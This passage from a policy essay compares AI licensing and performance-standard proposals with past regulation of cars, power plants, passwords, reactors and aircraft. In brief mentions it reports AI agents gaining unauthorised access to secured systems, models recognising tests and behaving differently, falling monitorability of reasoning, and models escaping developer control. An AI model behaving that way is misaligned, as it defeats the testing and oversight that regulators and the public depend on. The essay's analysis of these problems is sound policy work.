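The National AI Charter, a framework that Jayapal released on 1 October 2026, does both. It is not yet a bill. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, while a new federal authority would approve smaller companies. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear how many businesses would need a charter.

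Some of the charter's conditions are specific. Companies would need an emergency shutdown control that federal inspectors could trigger, an independent chief safety officer, and board seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Other conditions concern industry structure, such as a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But the main safety condition is open-ended. Companies would have to demonstrate in isolated government facilities that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them.

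The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, leaves more to the future regulator. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026), companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and approval before deploying them. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

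Its central prohibition depends on recognising superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to gain unauthorised access to secured systems. OpenAI's agents have already done that, so they could count as superintelligence if a system has to meet only one criterion rather than several.

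Supporters of both proposals compare AI with industries that already need permission to operate. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework by pointing to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Another Common Dreams article quotes Casar's complaint that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

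These comparisons are fair complaints about how little the law requires of AI companies, but they are less helpful for deciding what a licence should require. A health department can set conditions for a food truck because scientists know how cold a refrigerator must be to slow the growth of bacteria. American drug regulators don't need to know how a new drug works, but since 1962 the law has required evidence from well-controlled studies that it is effective. An AI authority has no comparable test for whether a highly capable model will behave safely after release.

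The main objection to licensing is that an authority can't set sensible conditions without evidence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for instance, would have a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, but Ziosi and colleagues found no scientific consensus on how to remove a dangerous capability permanently. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that her system would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control or "facilitate crime". Taken literally, this ban would cover every general-purpose model, since a model that can write good emails can also write fraudulent ones.

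The problem also arises outside licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, arguing that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist".

If nobody can yet say what would make advanced AI safe, one answer is for companies to wait until somebody can, which is in effect what Sanders and Casar's pause would have them do. The disagreement is then about who should bear the consequences of not knowing, either companies and their customers, who would go without better models during a pause, or the public, who would otherwise live with risks that nobody can measure well.

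The case for waiting is stronger if researchers could gather the missing evidence in the meantime. They could probably gather some of it by continuing to study existing models, but they couldn't study problems that appear only in new designs. The fall in monitorability that OpenAI found in Astra may be one such problem, if the model's unusual architecture caused it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that also supports the Kill Switch Act, proposes something less drastic. A regulator would base its standards on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, so it could begin with practices that specialists already accept. It would never lower the standards. That rule suits a required level of security better than a required technique, because a technique can stop working. If an imminent threat developed faster than the standards could address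 it, the government could use an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. The court would presumably want some of the same evidence that the regulator lacked when it wrote its standards.

Jayapal's charter authority could enforce many of its conditions without waiting for better safety science. Inspectors can test a shutdown control and check who sits on a board. They would struggle most with the requirement that a high-risk system be shown to be safe. If they had to decide, they might well fall back on checking whether an applicant used the same techniques as the largest developers. The condition would then be, in practice, a prescriptive rule requiring the methods those developers chose.

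## When a required technique outlasts the evidence for it

A regulator that copied the leading developers' methods into its rules would do little harm if it dropped each method as soon as a better one appeared, but regulators in other industries have often been slow to do this. The delay usually has more than one cause.

### How lock-in happens

Changing a rule takes time even when hardly anybody opposes the change. American headlamps are a good example. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108 requires cars to have an upper and a lower beam, and limits how bright each may be in different directions. Adaptive driving beams don't fit this pattern because they use a camera to detect other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers, leaving the rest of the road about as bright as with an upper beam.

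European regulators have allowed adaptive beams since 2006. Toyota asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to allow them in the United States in 2013, and Volkswagen and BMW later applied for temporary exemptions. NHTSA proposed a new rule in October 2018 and finalized it in February 2022, nearly nine years after Toyota's petition.

The old standard didn't clearly prohibit adaptive beams, but NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) attributes their absence from American roads largely to manufacturers' uncertainty about whether it allowed them. NHTSA also felt unable to copy the European test, in which an engineer drives the car on public roads and judges whether the beam dazzles anyone. American law requires safety standards to be objective, so NHTSA developed a track test that measures how much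 light would reach other drivers. It then did more testing and simplified the procedure after manufacturers complained about the cost of building special hardware for the American market. This work made compliance easier to check but took time.

Four years later, very few American vehicles have adaptive beams, though newer Tesla and Rivian models do, according to Land Line's *NHTSA looks to dim headlight glare*. Axios' *Relief from ultra-bright headlights is coming* (2023) reports that experts expected the American versions to be less effective because NHTSA hadn't matched Europe's limits on light intensity. The agency, whose limits on brightness date from 1997, now plans to rewrite its lighting standards again. Shepardson's *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator says the current standards still keep manufacturers from using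 the latest safety technology.

It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. NHTSA considered it impracticable to estimate the benefits of adaptive beams. Shepardson cites a study of 11 states in which glare was a factor in only one or two of every 1,000 night-time crashes. But poor visibility contributed to far more crashes, and adaptive beams would help with that too.

Some people also have a financial reason to keep a rule. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency limited new coal-fired power stations to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A power company could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, much of which came from western states. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide however clean their coal was. The agency set that percentage at 70% to 90% in 1979. The rule was written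 as a performance standard, but in practice it required plants to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases.

In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the scrubber requirement to an alliance between environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. The producers would have lost customers if power companies could comply by switching to western coal. Ackerman and Hassler argued that universal scrubbing would cost billions of dollars and could even make the air dirtier in some places. The requirement made new plants more expensive, which gave companies a reason to keep running old ones that the rule didn't cover.

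Congress dropped the percentage requirement in 1990, 13 years after adopting it. It instead capped the industry's total sulphur dioxide emissions and let companies trade allowances, and many switched to low-sulphur coal. Until then, even a company that disliked scrubbers might have had mixed feelings about repeal once it had bought one, because it couldn't recover the money and repeal would let a new competitor avoid the same expense.

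The scrubber requirement also affected research. David Popp, an economist who studied scrubber patents, reported in 2003 that inventions from before 1990 had made scrubbers cheaper to run, but only later ones made them remove more sulphur dioxide. Companies earned no credit under the old rule for exceeding the required percentage, so inventors had little reason to improve removal until the trading system made every extra ton removed worth money.

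Officials may also hesitate to remove a safeguard that no longer helps. Few people notice the cost of keeping it, but officials take the blame if they remove it and an accident follows. They may also have to show that the safeguard is useless, which is difficult when a lack of accidents could mean that it works. NHTSA's *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026) promises faster removal of "vestigial regulations with no safety benefit", provided the agency can demonstrate that they have none. Even removing obsolete text can take over a year. NHTSA proposed trimming 16 rules in May 2025, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency published 14 final rules removing such text in June 2026.

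Password rules lasted partly because of this caution. For years, security departments made people mix capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords and change them every few months. NIST guidance helped spread both practices in the early 2000s. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina used the password histories of more than 7,700 accounts to test forced changes. Given an account's old password, they could work out a later one within seconds in about 41% of cases, because people tended to make small, predictable alterations.

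NIST advised against both rules in June 2017. Enzoic, a company that sells password security products, notes that NIST has since strengthened the wording from "should not" to "shall not". The current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only proof of identity and eight when it is part of a multi-factor login. It requires login systems to reject common or compromised passwords and allows them to force a change only if there is evidence of compromise.

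By then, other organisations had written the old advice into their own rules, which did not automatically change when NIST corrected its guidance. Version 4.0 of the payment card industry's security standard, published in 2022, still required passwords to mix letters and numbers. Where a password was the only protection, the standard also required changing it every 90 days unless the company continually assessed the account's security. A retailer that followed NIST's advice exactly could therefore have had trouble with its card audit.

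Lock-in can also happen when a rule permits alternatives but makes one method much easier to approve. The American government issued its basic licensing rules for nuclear reactors, known as Part 50, in 1956. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 2026), they were designed for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Companies with other kinds of reactor had to seek exemptions from requirements that didn't suit their designs. Light-water companies could avoid this and draw on decades of earlier applications and operating data, so their research spending was more likely to lead to a licence.

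A 2019 act of Congress required a licensing framework open to any reactor technology. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), better known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, seventy years after Part 50. Applicants can use it or the older routes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

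Other designs were still possible under Part 50. The commission approved construction of Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor, in March 2026, before Part 53 took effect. New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade* reports that the technical review took less than 18 months. It also lists other reasons Americans stopped building reactors, including high costs, lawsuits and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The light-water rules probably discouraged alternatives, but it would be unfair to blame them for the whole decline.

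### How quickly a mistake has to be corrected

A small model with invented numbers helps to show why delay matters. Suppose a legislature requires an AI safety technique that has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it is worth 10 units a year for five years, or 50 in total. If it doesn't, it displaces better practice at a cost of 20 units a year until the legislature repeals the rule after T years. The expected value of the mandate is:

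0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20T = 30 − 8T

The mandate is therefore worth having only if the legislature corrects a mistake within 3.75 years. The table also includes a technique with an 80% chance of working, for which the expected value is 40 − 4T.

| Years until repeal if the technique fails | Expected value at 60% confidence | Expected value at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 36 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
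| 3.75 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | −10 | 20 |
| 9 | −42 | 4 |

How quickly a bad rule is repealed can matter as much as confidence in the technique. Suppose the legislature is 60% confident that the technique works and would normally take five years to repeal a bad rule, so that the mandate has an expected value of −10. Halving the delay would raise the expected value to 10. If repeal still took five years, the legislature would need enough evidence to be about 73% confident before it acted to get the same improvement. Legislatures usually put much more effort into deciding whether a technique works than into setting up ways to find out later if it doesn't.

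The model overstates the value of mandates by assuming that a technique that works will be useful for five years and then do no harm. In practice, the rule may stay in force after the technique has become outdated. If the legislature also takes T years to remove an outdated rule, and the rule does 20 units of harm a year in the meantime, the mandate's expected value falls to 30 − 20T. That value is positive only if the legislature can respond within 18 months.

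The model may be too harsh in assuming that a failed technique does twice as much harm each year as a successful one does good. That could be true of a required training method that stops developers from using a better one, but it is unlikely to be true of a duty to keep logs. If a failed technique did only 2 units of harm a year instead of 20, the original mandate would break even at 37.5 years, and slow repeal would hardly matter.

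The model also leaves out techniques that partly work, developers who would have used the technique anyway, and the cost of complying with a rule that succeeds. It doesn't account for how the mandate itself might produce or suppress evidence. If every developer has to use the same method, for example, researchers can't compare those who use it with those who don't. And the model treats every repeal as correct, though governments sometimes repeal good rules.

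### Mandates that lasted well

One such repeal came in 1981, when NHTSA withdrew a rule, not yet in effect, that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency hadn't justified its decision, partly because it had barely considered requiring airbags alone. NHTSA issued a new requirement in 1984, and Congress later required frontal airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

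Early airbags saved many lives but also killed some people, including children, in crashes they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA's rule was partly responsible, because its crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at up to 30 miles per hour, which encouraged manufacturers to fit airbags that inflated with great force. NHTSA changed the test in 1997 to allow less powerful airbags, and in 2000 it required designs that reduced the danger to children and small adults. Investigators have linked more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags, nearly 90% of them in vehicles made before 1998. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017.

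Seat belts have an even better record. The federal government required them in new cars from 1968, and NHTSA estimates that they saved nearly 15,000 lives in 2017. The agency revised this mandate too, requiring shoulder belts in the outer rear seats from the end of 1989, because a lap belt left the upper body free to move.

Because of one of its additions, most cars from the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after those cars went on sale. The correction was very quick, but Congress was responding to complaints rather than to evidence that the device failed to save lives.

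Boiler codes were more prescriptive still. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state passed a boiler law two years later, and other states began writing rules that didn't match. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a uniform code in 1915. It specified which materials manufacturers could use, how to calculate wall thickness, how to join the plates and what safety valves to fit. Many states and cities then made the code law. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even as boilers ran at higher pressures, although better steel and regular inspection also contributed.

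ASME kept revising the code. It originally wrote the code for riveted boilers, but in 1931 it accepted welded drums if the manufacturer X-rayed the welds. The early code also required a safety factor of five, meaning the metal had to be about five times as strong as its ordinary load required. ASME reduced the factor to four in the middle of the century and to 3.5 in 1999, as materials and inspection methods improved. It now publishes a new edition every two years.

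The same regulator can be good at revising one rule and bad at revising another. NHTSA was responsible for seat belts and airbags as well as headlamps. One difference is that investigators could examine a low-speed crash and find that the airbag had killed a child, which gave NHTSA a strong reason to act, but nobody could point to a particular pedestrian who would have lived if a car had been fitted with adaptive beams.

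The technology also matters. Engineers knew how boilers burst, and a boiler built in 1925 failed in much the same ways as one built in 1915. They could therefore improve one part of the code without reconsidering the rest. ASME's standing committees of engineers could also revise the code without waiting for Congress, though states still had to adopt each new edition.

Regulators can also revise a rule to give an immature technology more time. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers to meet its new automatic braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator said the technology hadn't progressed as much as expected. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the proposal would delay only the stricter requirements. The extension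 would avoid lock-in if NHTSA is right about the technical problems, but otherwise drivers will wait two more years for better brakes.

### Where AI techniques fit

Some AI safety practices resemble the boiler code. People will probably keep trying to steal model weights, and encryption and access control will probably keep making theft harder. But rules requiring access control can still become outdated if they specify how to do it, as password rules did by requiring changes every 90 days. A more general duty to control who can log in would have aged well.

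A technique that depends on how a model works can become ineffective even if the evidence for it was sound when the legislature required it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, lost some of its promise within about 14 months. Steam doesn't respond to a boiler code, but attackers look for ways round a new filter, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

AI regulators would also find it harder to notice a mistake. NHTSA could investigate airbag deaths because police record fatal crashes. AI companies and governments don't yet share a definition of a reportable incident, and a failed monitor may leave no sign that it missed anything. In the model, T includes the time it takes to discover that a technique has failed. For AI, that could take longer than amending the rule.

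Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, note that a rule can also require technology that doesn't exist. Their example is watermarking, whose reliability specialists dispute, particularly for text. This is worse than the bad outcome in the model, where developers can at least comply. If nobody can comply, the regulator has to punish everyone, punish nobody, or accept a token effort. Guha and colleagues warn that regulation that ignores feasibility may become "window dressing".

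NIST could do for AI some of what ASME does for boilers, but its usual pace may be too slow. Temoshok and colleagues published the first draft of their password guidance in December 2022 and the final version in July 2025. That pace is reasonable for passwords, but frontier AI developers replaced their best models several times over the same period. Sunset clauses could shorten the delay, as could standards that an agency can amend without new legislation.

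Revising rules faster takes experienced staff, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is finding. In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from federal demonstration reactors. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must still identify differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. This seems a sensible way to count research towards the approval of new designs.

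FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents of the rule fear it will weaken independent oversight. An NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows". An agency that updated its list of required AI techniques every year would need specialists who could judge whether the improvements developers claimed were real, and it would have to compete with those developers to hire them.

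Until an agency can make such corrections quickly, a legislature has the most reason to be cautious about rules that prescribe how developers design or train their models. A useless training requirement could prevent every developer from adopting a better method, including the developer that discovered it, while a useless logging requirement wastes only some storage and staff time.

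## How performance standards work and where they have failed

A performance standard avoids much of this risk because it regulates the result and leaves design and training to the developer. A developer can adopt a better training method immediately, without waiting for a legislature to repeal an old rule. But how much freedom the developer gets depends on how the regulator writes the standard.

### The parts of a performance standard

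Automatic emergency braking is a useful example because many of these systems use neural networks to recognise cars and pedestrians. The intended outcome of the American standard, which NHTSA adopted in 2024 and now wants to postpone, is fewer crashes. NHTSA can't count a car's crashes before it goes on sale, so its metric is whether the car touches an obstacle on a test track. The threshold is no contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. A test procedure fixes the obstacles, speeds and lighting. Manufacturers certify their own cars before selling them, and NHTSA buys and tests a sample afterwards. The sanction is a recall, possibly with a fine.

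Manufacturers may use cameras, radar, lasers or anything else that stops the car in time. But any part of the standard could take this freedom away. If the threshold is strict enough, only one technology may meet it, as when the 1979 sulphur dioxide rule pushed power companies into buying scrubbers. A test procedure can have the same effect, as NHTSA's early crash test did when it encouraged forceful airbags.

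An AI standard could dictate design just as easily. Suppose a regulator limits how often a model may deceive its users, and measures deception by having a monitor read the model's written reasoning. A model that reasons without words couldn't pass, however honest it was, so the standard would in effect require an architecture that reasons in words.

When firms are tested and how they are penalized for failing also affect what they do. A developer that has to pass only once, before release, can change its model a week later without retesting it. One that has to pass again after every update will prefer methods it can retest cheaply. If the fine is smaller than the cost of complying, a firm can choose to pay it instead.

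A regulator could give firms more freedom by leaving the test procedure vague, but then firms couldn't be sure of passing, and two inspectors might disagree about the same product. An exact procedure solves both problems and also shows firms precisely what to design for.

The best argument for accepting these difficulties is that performance standards let firms find their own ways to comply. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90%. Most manufacturers expected to need catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine. Honda redesigned the engine to burn fuel more completely, and in government tests in 1972 it met the limits planned for 1975 without a converter. If Congress had required converters, Honda would have had to pay for a device it didn't need. Honda started fitting converters too when limits on nitrogen oxides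 later became stricter, and Congress didn't have to change the law to permit either method.

Other performance standards have worked less well. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) accepts that such standards have advantages in theory but urges decision makers to look closely at how a regulator will enforce each alternative.

### Leaky buildings, diesel engines and aircraft

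New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. Builders could copy an official design or persuade the local council or a private certifier that their own would work. Many chose a fashionable Mediterranean style, with small eaves or none and smooth cladding fixed directly to the timber frame. Later in the decade they could also build the frames from untreated pine. When water got behind the cladding it couldn't drain away, and the frames rotted.

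The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. That is the top of the range in a 2009 estimate for the government. The estimate's central figure was about 42,000, still a very large number for a country of about four million people.

The code required a sensible outcome but lacked a metric and a test that could show, before anybody moved in, whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for decades, so officials approved designs largely on judgement. The sanction also failed, because many of the building companies no longer existed by the time the rot appeared, and owners sued their councils instead. The political scientist Peter May argued in 2003 that New Zealand had given builders more freedom without making anyone properly accountable for the results. In 2004 the government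 moved partly back towards prescription, and its official designs began to specify treated timber and, behind many claddings, a drainage gap. A duty on AI developers to prevent "undue risk" would have much the same weakness as the original code.

Volkswagen's regulators had an exact metric, threshold and test. The American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and a laboratory measured emissions while the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test, partly by detecting that the steering wheel wasn't turning, and applied the full emissions controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide before the Environmental Protection Agency exposed it in September 2015.

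American law already banned such software, but the official test couldn't detect it because the cars complied whenever a laboratory ran the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Something similar had happened earlier with heavy truck engines, which had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mixture to favour responsiveness over clean exhaust, as The Regulatory Review explains. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million after the agency sued in 1998, its largest enforcement settlement at the time. Volkswagen later faced a judgment of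 $14.7 billion.

In both cases the test procedure failed because it was predictable and differed from ordinary driving. The sanction against Volkswagen was severe, but came only after outsiders had measured emissions in another way. In 2017 European regulators added road tests with portable equipment, which are much harder for a car's software to recognise. AI regulators would face a similar problem, but whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, a model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it to.

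Aviation has a much better record with a numerical target. Large aircraft must meet a rule that any failure condition with catastrophic effects be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The number comes from some rough arithmetic. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about 10% of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically. The limit for each is then:

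1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination would occur. If three hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Because independence is hard to guarantee, the rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

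This calculation doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes and doesn't wear out like a pump. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on one computer. Regulators therefore accept evidence that developers followed DO-178, an industry standard that doesn't assign a failure rate to the finished program. Under it, developers trace their code to written requirements and test it more thoroughly where a failure would be more dangerous.

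Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, present aviation as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for very complex systems. They report that no commercial crash has come from a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor, killing 346 people. The software worked as specified. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct it quickly, so the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures didn't apply.

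The target has worked well for systems such as hydraulics, where engineers could support it with measured failure rates and independent backups. For software, which AI more closely resembles, aviation regulators have mainly assessed how developers work.

### Which AI proposals state a testable result

Some narrow AI products, such as automatic braking, already have to meet performance standards. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an acceptable death rate of one per ten million hours of operation. Other laws include only some parts of a performance standard. New York City requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools that compares how often they select people of different sexes and races, and employers must publish the results. But the city sets no passing score, so this law lets an employer keep using a tool that scores badly. The EU AI Act requires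 high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but as Levy and Perl point out, it doesn't put a number on acceptable risk.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. The government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

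These figures specify how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of helping somebody kill 51 people, a judge would have to decide whether that is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths. The threshold would also exclude a model that was certain to help kill 40 people but did little other damage, yet it might cover one with a modest chance of helping to kill 51. A developer couldn't run a test before release to find out whether its model crossed the threshold.

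The draft therefore sets a demanding condition for emergency intervention rather than a performance standard. To turn it into a standard, Congress would have to add a probability, such as one in 10,000 per year, and say what evidence a developer must produce. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk."

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation built on five principles. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quotes the first four at some length, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives more detail on the fifth.

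| Principle | What the law would require | Kind of duty | Does it state a testable result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks at release and when training or internal use of a new frontier model begins; disclose serious incidents | Management-based | No |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to government or licensed testers; authorities could block an "unacceptable risk" | A test with an open-ended pass mark | Only once somebody defines "unacceptable" |
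| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have | Prescribed means | No, though an inspector can check the access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models | Prescribed means | No, though an inspector can check the dates |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet safety and security standards that match the model's capabilities, or face a block on training or deployment | Performance standard | Yes in form, but without values |

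The last principle comes closest to a performance standard, and it needs two thresholds, one for when a model is capable enough to need stronger protection and one for how safe it must then be. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes possible checkpoints at which a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. The proposal is an early outline, so it understandably doesn't yet specify the properties or how much of each is enough, though these are the hardest parts to write.

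The waiting period is far more precise but less closely connected to safety. It would give researchers time to study a new model before using it to build the next one, but a developer that waited 90 days and learned nothing would still comply. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically.

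The essay also differs greatly from Anthropic's draft bill. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk through a defined administrative process, whereas under the draft it could do so only if there were a risk of near-term catastrophe and a judge approved. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, also quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would restrict the government's power to block models. Anthropic could easily answer this criticism by supporting a bill with all five principles.

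The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments and tests but doubts that they would constrain companies. He doesn't know how a legislature could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find difficult to game. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the more basic objection that scientists and regulators can't reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval might just help companies reassure the public while they continue to act dangerously. If they are right about the science, adding numbers to the last principle would make it look more rigorous without making anyone safer.

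In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, the regulator publicly sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. They compare the acceptable failure rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. In the second stage, a statistical test estimates an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals.

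The proposal's example is a camera system for automatic braking. The regulator lists the conditions that might make it fail, such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and gives each a share of the permitted risk. The risk from each condition is how often it occurs multiplied by how often the system then fails, and the system's total risk is the sum of these. To estimate how often the system fails under a condition, a tester takes images that it classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the confidence the system assigns to a wrong answer. This proposal is the clearest of the three because it states a result that somebody could test.

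However, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for the brakes, and their own mathematics shows how demanding that is. They suggest using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance, but don't give the answer. For a permitted failure rate of δ and 99% confidence, even a system that never failed during testing would need about this many samples:

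n = ln(100) ÷ 2δ²

If δ is one in 100, n is about 23,000. If δ is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 quintillion, and a tester checking a million images per second would need more than 70,000 years. Sharper formulas could reduce n to several billion samples, all of which would have to pass, but the tester would also need extremely accurate estimates. In one check on text with random typing errors, the method's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is a good result for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than a one-in-a-billion limit.

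The two stages would be more practical if a regulator chose a more modest limit. For frontier AI, the method's larger weakness is that it covers random variation but excludes deliberate attacks. A language model that handles typing errors well may still help someone who has spent a week looking for a jailbreak. Levy and Perl acknowledge this exclusion, and also that their braking example is a proof of concept rather than a test of a real product.

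Performance standards can test a product against people who are trying to defeat it. Since the early 1970s, American regulators have tested child-resistant packaging by giving it to groups of small children. Under the present rule, up to 200 children get five minutes with the package, a demonstration of how to open it, and another five minutes. At least 80% must still fail to open it. The manufacturer can use any cap that passes. A comparable AI standard might give a panel of skilled testers a fixed number of hours and require that no more than a stated share of them obtain prohibited help. Unlike successive groups of children, attackers share what they learn, so the regulator would have to renew its panel regularly.

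## Whether AI safety outcomes can be measured well enough

A panel of testers can find weaknesses that turn up within a few hours. Many of the failures that worry legislators are probably much rarer, and a regulator that set a limit on them would need a way to tell whether a developer had met it.

### Counting rare failures

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before that chance drops below 5%:

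(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 runs without a failure, the developer can claim a rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million such runs. A service that handled a billion requests a day and failed at that rate would still fail a thousand times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often.

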